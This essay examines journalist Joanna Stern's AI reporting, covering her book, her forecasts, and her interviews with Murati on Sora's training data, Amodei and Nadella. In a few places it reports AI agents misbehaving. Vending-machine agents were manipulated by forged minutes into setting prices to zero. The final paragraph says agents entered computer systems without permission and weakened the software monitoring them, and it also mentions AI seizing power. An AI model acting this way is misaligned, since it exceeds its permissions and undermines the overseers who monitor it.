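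Stern told The Verge that she had hoped for more regulation by the time the book came out. She most wants rules on which conversations chatbots may have with children and teenagers, and in May 2026 she guessed that these would take two or three years. The book therefore ends with six rules for readers to adopt themselves, including one left blank for them to fill in. She admits that leaving this to readers is unfair. It is also hard, since a parent can keep a toy out of the house but cannot see how a company has trained the chatbot on a friend's phone.

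By August Stern was arguing that AI regulation should begin at the local level, according to Crooked Media's *The Journalist Who Let AI Run Her Life For a Year* (2026). A school district can decide which chatbots its pupils use, and a county can refuse a data center. She had visited a data center in Virginia, where some of the machines were used to search for new drugs, and told WOSU that the same resources also went into videos of hamsters flying out of planes. A town can weigh those uses against its power supply. Companion apps were what frightened her, and a town has much less control over an app whose maker is in another state.

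### Her verdict on hype, and how it has aged

Stern (2026) sent her readers a list of conclusions on January 1, 2026, in *Not Another Year-End Email*. She wrote both that "a lot of this is hype" and that "a lot of this isn't hype". During 2025, she said, chatbots had hallucinated less, image and video models had become dramatically better, and agents had begun to work, "kinda". When the tools worked, they saved real time, but they could also replace people. She had replaced a human researcher on the book with AI that was nearly as good and much cheaper, and then interviewed the researcher about it.

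On the hype side of her verdict, Stern cited the glitches and trade-offs that became obvious with daily use and predicted, "The magic, do-everything AI is not showing up anytime soon."

For work done on a computer, that forecast had proved too cautious by the fall of 2026. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025, early in Stern's year, models could succeed half the time on tasks of about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached as much as 27 hours on its new, harder tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are largely software work, and succeeding half the time is not good enough for someone who wants a flight booked. But ordinary customers now have general agents too. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts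 a user connects, and Fortune reported that they became available on December 2 to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in October, according to CNA, that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, its rival agent.

Stern was changing her mind well before then. In May she told WOSU that AI coding had advanced so far since the end of 2025 that she would have done parts of the book differently, and that she was now making things she would once have needed an engineer for. She also told The Verge that people don't need AI to match human intelligence in general. She thought existing models were good enough, but that someone needed to build better products around them. She called this "artificial enough intelligence". Patel was less impressed, and argued that no consumer AI product was yet great in the way the iPhone had been.

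Her forecast has held up much better for housework. The laundry robot she tried in the summer of 2025 worked without a human operator, but it folded only T-shirts, took at least a minute on each, and could need up to seven minutes to position a crumpled one. Homes are hard for robots partly because everything in them moves. In May she called the idea that home robots would arrive within two years "just a lie". That deadline is well over a year away, but Neo had not reached ordinary customers by early November.

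### The limits of self-experiment

Critics liked the book. Publishers Weekly's review, *I Am Not a Robot* (2026), praised its "balanced, clear-eyed assessments", and The Paper's *In 'I Am Not a Robot,' AI gets weirdly, wonderfully personal* admired its humor and simplicity. Topol called it a terrific primer, though he had worked with Stern on some of her videos. The most useful reservation comes from another review on Book Marks, which described the book as a performance in which Stern decides whether kinds of AI are good for her, "as an individual". The same reviewer thought the book showed how little the term "AI" explains when it covers a mammogram reader, a car and a boyfriend.

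Because Stern checks answers by habit, her year with AI probably understates the harm from errors and may overstate the tools' usefulness. Her memory is also fallible. She told Masters of Scale that AI had let her finish the book about two years sooner, while Publishers Weekly reported a saving of at least six months. Both can be true, but the difference matters to a reader deciding whether to pay for a subscription.

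Stern's reporting could also affect the events she was covering. In the spring of 2025 she took her family to Phoenix and rode only in Waymo's driverless taxis, more than 40 times in a week. Her younger son fell asleep within minutes of getting into one. On one ride, with her older son beside her, the car braked sharply and veered to within a few feet of a concrete wall, apparently because her videographer was leaning out of another car's window to film them. Stern wrote that it was the only time she had been "genuinely scared" in a Waymo.

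An ordinary passenger would almost certainly not have had that ride, so it isn't evidence that one trip in 40 is frightening. It was still a failure. Stern pointed out that a human driver would have understood the camera at once and perhaps smiled at it, and cities contain plenty of other people doing odd things near traffic. One family's spring break rides are too few to show how often such moments occur, or whether human drivers have more of them. That would take records from millions of miles of driving, which Waymo has.

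## Interviews with executives, and the question of catastrophic risk

Stern could not have gathered Waymo's driving records herself by riding in its taxis, nor could she have compiled the list of videos that an AI company used to train its model. To learn about such things she has to ask the people in charge, who often have reasons to be vague. She interviewed Mira Murati of OpenAI in March 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic in January 2025 and Satya Nadella of Microsoft in October 2026.

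### Mira Murati and Sora's training data

In February 2024 OpenAI demonstrated Sora, software that turned a written description into a realistic video clip up to a minute long. The next month The Wall Street Journal published *OpenAI Made Me Crazy Videos* (2024), Stern's interview with Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, which dealt partly with cost and timing. Hetzner (2024), in *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern*, reported that when asked whether Sora might come out before that November's American elections, Murati said OpenAI would release nothing it wasn't confident about with regard to the elections. OpenAI released Sora in December, after the vote.

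Stern had prepared for the less comfortable subject of Sora's training data. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI's CTO Won't Discuss Training Data for AI Video Generator Sora* (2024), she sent OpenAI her own descriptions for Sora to turn into clips. The finished video showed Sora's output beside scenes from the animated film *Ferdinand* and *SpongeBob*, while Stern wondered aloud whether the model had learned from them. The part about training data lasted about three minutes.

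The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, which follows copyright suits against AI companies, printed the exchange in *OpenAI's Mira Murati says she is "not sure" what videos used to train Sora*. Stern asked what data OpenAI had used to train Sora, and Murati said it was publicly available and licensed data. Stern asked whether that meant videos on YouTube, and Murati said she was "actually not sure about that." She said that videos from Facebook and Instagram might be in the data if they were publicly available to use, but that she wasn't confident. When Stern brought up Shutterstock, a stock-image company with which OpenAI had a known deal, Murati said she was "not going to go into the details" and repeated her first answer. After the interview, she confirmed that the licensed data included Shutterstock content.

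A less persistent interviewer might have accepted her first answer, but "publicly available" can mean either that the owner has put a video online for anyone to reuse or only that anyone can watch it. Stern's question about YouTube forced a choice between these meanings. Saying yes would have invited a dispute with YouTube, and saying no would have been risky if it was false. "Not sure" was safer legally but looked bad coming from the person in charge of the technology. In *OpenAI's Lies and Half-Truths*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, called it "all but inconceivable" that she didn't know. Stern advertised the interview on X by inviting people to stay for the "non-answers".

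Murati's refusal is harder to interpret because she also wouldn't discuss Shutterstock on camera, even though the answer was harmless, the deal was already public, and she confirmed it soon afterward. Someone told not to name any sources would have behaved the same way whether or not OpenAI had used YouTube. The exchange is good evidence that the company didn't want to disclose its sources, but much weaker evidence of what they were.

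Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, said in April 2024 that training Sora on YouTube videos would be a "clear violation" of the site's terms of service, but that he did not know whether OpenAI had done it. According to Confino (2024), in *OpenAI could be in a 'clear violation' of YouTube's terms of service*, Mohan told Bloomberg to ask OpenAI, then apparently remembered Stern's interview and added, "I guess they were asked." Mohan wasn't neutral, because YouTube belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which builds rival AI models and would like to have the videos for itself.

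Some of Murati's defenders argued that people who publish on the open internet should expect AI companies to learn from it. OpenAI takes a similar legal position, relying on fair use, an American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. It told the British House of Lords that building models like its own without copyrighted material was "impossible". But fair use is a defense to a copyright claim, and Mohan was complaining about a broken contract, so winning on fair use would not settle his complaint.

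Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Controversial Interview About Sora* objected that a company confident of its legal position could say what it did. VentureBeat thought there was no chance OpenAI would do so while The New York Times and others were suing it over copyright. Its article focused more on whether the public understood the practice. Someone who posts a video of a child's birthday party may have agreed to let strangers watch it without imagining that it would help train a commercial product.

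News Corp, which owns the Journal's publisher, Dow Jones, gains if AI developers have to pay for what they use. It announced a licensing deal with OpenAI in May 2024, about ten weeks after the interview. Dow Jones is suing the AI search company Perplexity, one of 100 cases on Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026). There is no sign that this interest shaped Stern's questions, which were about video and not newspaper articles, but viewers had some reason to want to know about it.

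### What has come out since

Two months after the interview, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, faced the same question about YouTube. He talked at length about a new "social contract with the web" but, as 9to5Google (2024) noted, never mentioned YouTube. He said the company might have all the answers by 2026, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Again Refuses to Say if It Used Your Content* (2024).

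The Information had already reported in 2023 that OpenAI secretly used YouTube data to train some of its models other than Sora. A creator named Millette sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had transcribed millions of users' videos, and Tubefilter (2024) wrote that the transcripts reportedly went into GPT-4. GPT-4 is a text model, so even if the allegation is true, it doesn't show what OpenAI used to train Sora.

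The Washington Post tested the product, much as Stern would. In 2025 it made hundreds of Sora videos, some of which closely resembled the Netflix series *Wednesday* and the game *Minecraft*, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Is OpenAI's Video-Generating Tool 'Sora' Scraping Unauthorized YouTube Clips?*. Others carried the logos or watermarks of TikTok and Twitch. Joanna Materzynska, who studies AI datasets at MIT, told the Post that the model was "mimicking the training data". The watermarks are stronger evidence than Stern's side-by-side clips, because they are much less likely to appear by chance than a cartoon bull that resembles Ferdinand. The Post's test still can't identify the site OpenAI took a video from, since people upload copies of television shows to many sites.

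Since January 1, 2026, California has required AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The first of the 12 items on the state's list is the sources or owners of the datasets, which is roughly what Stern asked Murati about. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Goodwin, found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had named any datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and software-generated synthetic data. It adds that some of the material may be under copyright. Murati's answer was about as specific, though she did confirm Shutterstock as a source.

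Developers argue that their choice of data is a trade secret and that rivals could copy it. That is a plausible reason not to publish full details of the training data, but a weaker reason for refusing to say whether it included YouTube. Another law firm, Davis+Gilbert, noted that the law sets no specific penalty for companies that ignore it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI's copyright counsel asked the state's lawmakers not to go further and make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data.

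On April 3, 2026, two golf channels and the company behind the YouTube channel h3h3 Productions sued OpenAI over Sora, according to AI Law Wiki's *Ted Entertainment v OpenAI Inc*. Their *Class Action Complaint* alleges that OpenAI trained Sora on creators' videos, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but can't yet prove. That month, Tubefilter (2026) recalled Stern's question and noted that it had never received a concrete answer in court.

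OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora, which was using a lot of computing power while the company wanted to concentrate on business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app and website closed on April 26. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reported that the Sora team turned to simulating the physical world for robotics. The team may still use what it learned from the videos in that work.

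Stern's three-minute exchange gave other people a short, clear question and a recording of someone failing to answer it. YouTube's chief executive remembered the exchange, and reporters were still citing it two years later. But a court, unlike a journalist, can make a company open its files, so the lawsuit is now the most likely way for the creators to get an answer.

### Dario Amodei at Davos

Stern interviewed Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for about half an hour at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. The Wall Street Journal's (2025) description of the video begins with web browsing, voice and more advanced models for Claude and ends with the prediction that AI could reach human-level intelligence within a few years. BGR's *Anthropic CEO Says Claude May Match Some Of ChatGPT's Key Features* also mentions better memory for past conversations, a shortage of computing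 power, jobs, regulation and competition with China.

This mixture of product news and prediction is odd but useful. A subscriber could find out within months whether Claude had gained a voice mode, but Amodei's forecast was much larger and harder to check. He expected systems "better than almost all humans at almost everything", possibly by 2027 and probably not much later, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"*. He said they would eventually be better than all humans at everything, "even robotics", but Stern's laundry robot was still far from that a few months later.

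The method that worked with Murati is less useful here, because nobody can look up when AI will overtake people, whereas OpenAI had records of what it trained Sora on, whether or not Murati knew what was in them. An interviewer can still get the forecaster to commit to a range, which makes it harder to quietly push the date back later. Amodei's forecast has not changed much. A year after Davos, he wrote that such AI might be only one to two years away, which again points to 2027 or early 2028.

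He was vaguer about what would happen to people whose income and self-respect depend on their work. He told Stern that once that arrangement breaks down, "we're all going to have to sit down and figure it out." The answer was candid but contained no plan, and his company was building the technology as fast as it could.

Oprah Winfrey took up that tension when she interviewed Amodei in 2026. She had asked Claude for the most pressing question she could put to him. According to a transcript on Cockatoo, it suggested asking how he could justify, to people "who didn't get a vote", racing to build something that he thought might cause human extinction. Winfrey called it a "pretty damn good question". It is a good question, and it raises the risk of extinction, which questions about voice mode don't. But an executive can respond by talking about responsibility for several minutes without saying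 anything that later turns out to be false, which is much harder when the question is whether the company used YouTube.

### Satya Nadella and the agents in Windows

By the time Stern interviewed Nadella in October 2026, human extinction from AI had become an ordinary news subject. King Charles III had warned AI companies about "existential dangers" in September, Fortune reported. Stern asked Nadella whether AI is going to kill us, and her newsletter listed that question alongside a new laptop and Clippy, the cartoon paper clip that once offered help in Microsoft Office.

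"Runaway A.I., if it happens, is a real problem," Nadella told CBS in February 2023, according to Fortune (2023). In October 2026 he told Stern that companies should be more deliberate about how quickly they deploy AI systems as these become more powerful and autonomous, and that much of the scientific work still needed care. She reported this under a heading about cleaning up Copilot, the assistant that had annoyed many users when Microsoft added it throughout Windows.

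Most of Stern's account concerns agents. She pointed out that Windows runs on more than a billion computers, which could be both targets for rogue agents and the place where agents work. She thought it striking that Nadella, whose company builds both models and an operating system, would call every agent an "insider risk". The remark was less of a confession than it sounded, because he had already been saying in June that agents need identities of their own, as Okemwa (2026) reported in *You need to give them identities*. He may well be right about the danger, but the more dangerous agents are, the stronger the case for buying his company's operating system, which promises to contain them.

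Stern then asked whether people would need antivirus protection for their AI. "100%," Nadella said, and told her that Windows Defender, Microsoft's existing security software, would provide it. The question suits her audience because nearly all Windows users know what antivirus software is, while few have an opinion about containing autonomous systems.

The comparison also shows where the plan might be weak. Antivirus software was designed to find programs that don't belong on a computer, but an agent is there because the user gave it a job. The Journal's vending machine agents had permission to set prices, and they set them to zero because someone showed them forged minutes. Software that flags unauthorized actions might have missed this. Restricting an agent's permissions would limit the damage, but also the agent's usefulness. An agent that did Nadella's office work, for example, would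 have to read his email, to-do lists and customer information. He showed Stern an app he had built that brings these together, and made very sure that she blurred the screen.

### Everyday harm and catastrophic harm

The harms in Stern's reporting usually fall on identifiable people, such as a father on the telephone, a customer with a $20,000 robot, or a YouTuber whose videos may have trained a competitor. She includes people who don't choose to use AI, and told The Verge that someone who refuses ever to ride in a self-driving car will still have to drive next to one. The debate on catastrophic risk concerns harm that could reach everyone at once. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is one of the fullest statements of that case by someone who builds AI systems. Semafor summarized its main dangers as AI seizing power for itself, autocratic states using it for repression,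 and individuals using it to make biological weapons. A society might not recover from any of these, whereas it can compensate the victims of a bad product and fix the next version.

People who put present harms first reply, with good reason, that those harms have already happened and that companies are seldom held accountable for them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued in a March 2023 statement that talk of hypothetical AI dangers drew attention away from exploited workers, taken data and a flood of synthetic media. They wanted the law to make developers disclose their training data, which Stern asked Murati about a year later. When OpenAI closed Sora, a business and human rights site's introduction to Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026) noted complaints from civil society groups that Sora's harms would continue and that nobody had offered redress. Endicott (2026),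 in *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*, made the more ordinary complaint that AI executives keep describing science-fiction futures to people who wonder why their computer needs a chatbot. His headline quotes Nadella, who had said that the industry was "way too self-obsessed" and that the public wanted to see some benefits.

Timing used to separate everyday risks from catastrophic ones more clearly. Stern writes about what products do now, while catastrophe once seemed decades away. But according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei now expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and thinks AI more capable than everyone could come even sooner. A laptop bought in 2026 may still be in use by then. If he is right, it makes little sense to put off addressing the larger risks until the everyday ones are under control.

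But Amodei's evidence for his dates is different from Stern's. When Stern says that a robot took two minutes to fold a shirt, anyone can watch the video. Amodei extrapolates, arguing that AI has improved exponentially for a decade and, if that continues, will soon pass people at nearly everything. He concedes that this is "not certain". The trend is real, and waiting for a catastrophe to happen would defeat the purpose of predicting one. Still, a trend in capability is much better evidence that AI will become powerful than that it will act against people. For the second claim, Amodei relies on AI being unpredictable, which makes disaster plausible but doesn't show how likely it is.

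Stern's readers can do something about most of what she reports, even if she would like lawmakers to help them more. Individuals can't opt out of a biological weapon, so Amodei looks to governments and developers. He wants limits on chip exports to China, research into safe AI and rules on transparency. The two approaches are closest on transparency, because outsiders can't judge a company's safety or its training data if it keeps both secret. Marcus made the connection in 2024, when he listed what he considered OpenAI's half-truths and then remarked on what might happen if Altman's worst fears of rogue AI came true. He has a point, though a company facing copyright suits has a particular reason to keep quiet about the videos it trained on, and that secrecy doesn't prove it would hide a dangerous test result.

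In 2026, according to OpenAI and METR, AI agents entered computer systems without permission and in some cases weakened the software that was monitoring them. Such incidents are product failures of the kind Stern has always covered, but they are also small examples of the behavior that worries people like Amodei, so people concerned with either kind of risk could cite some of the same evidence. The incidents are part of the reason Stern, who once asked about Bing, was asking about rogue agents. They did less to settle who should act. A Windows user can restrict an agent's permissions or leave it switched off, but has no such control over an agent running inside an AI company.
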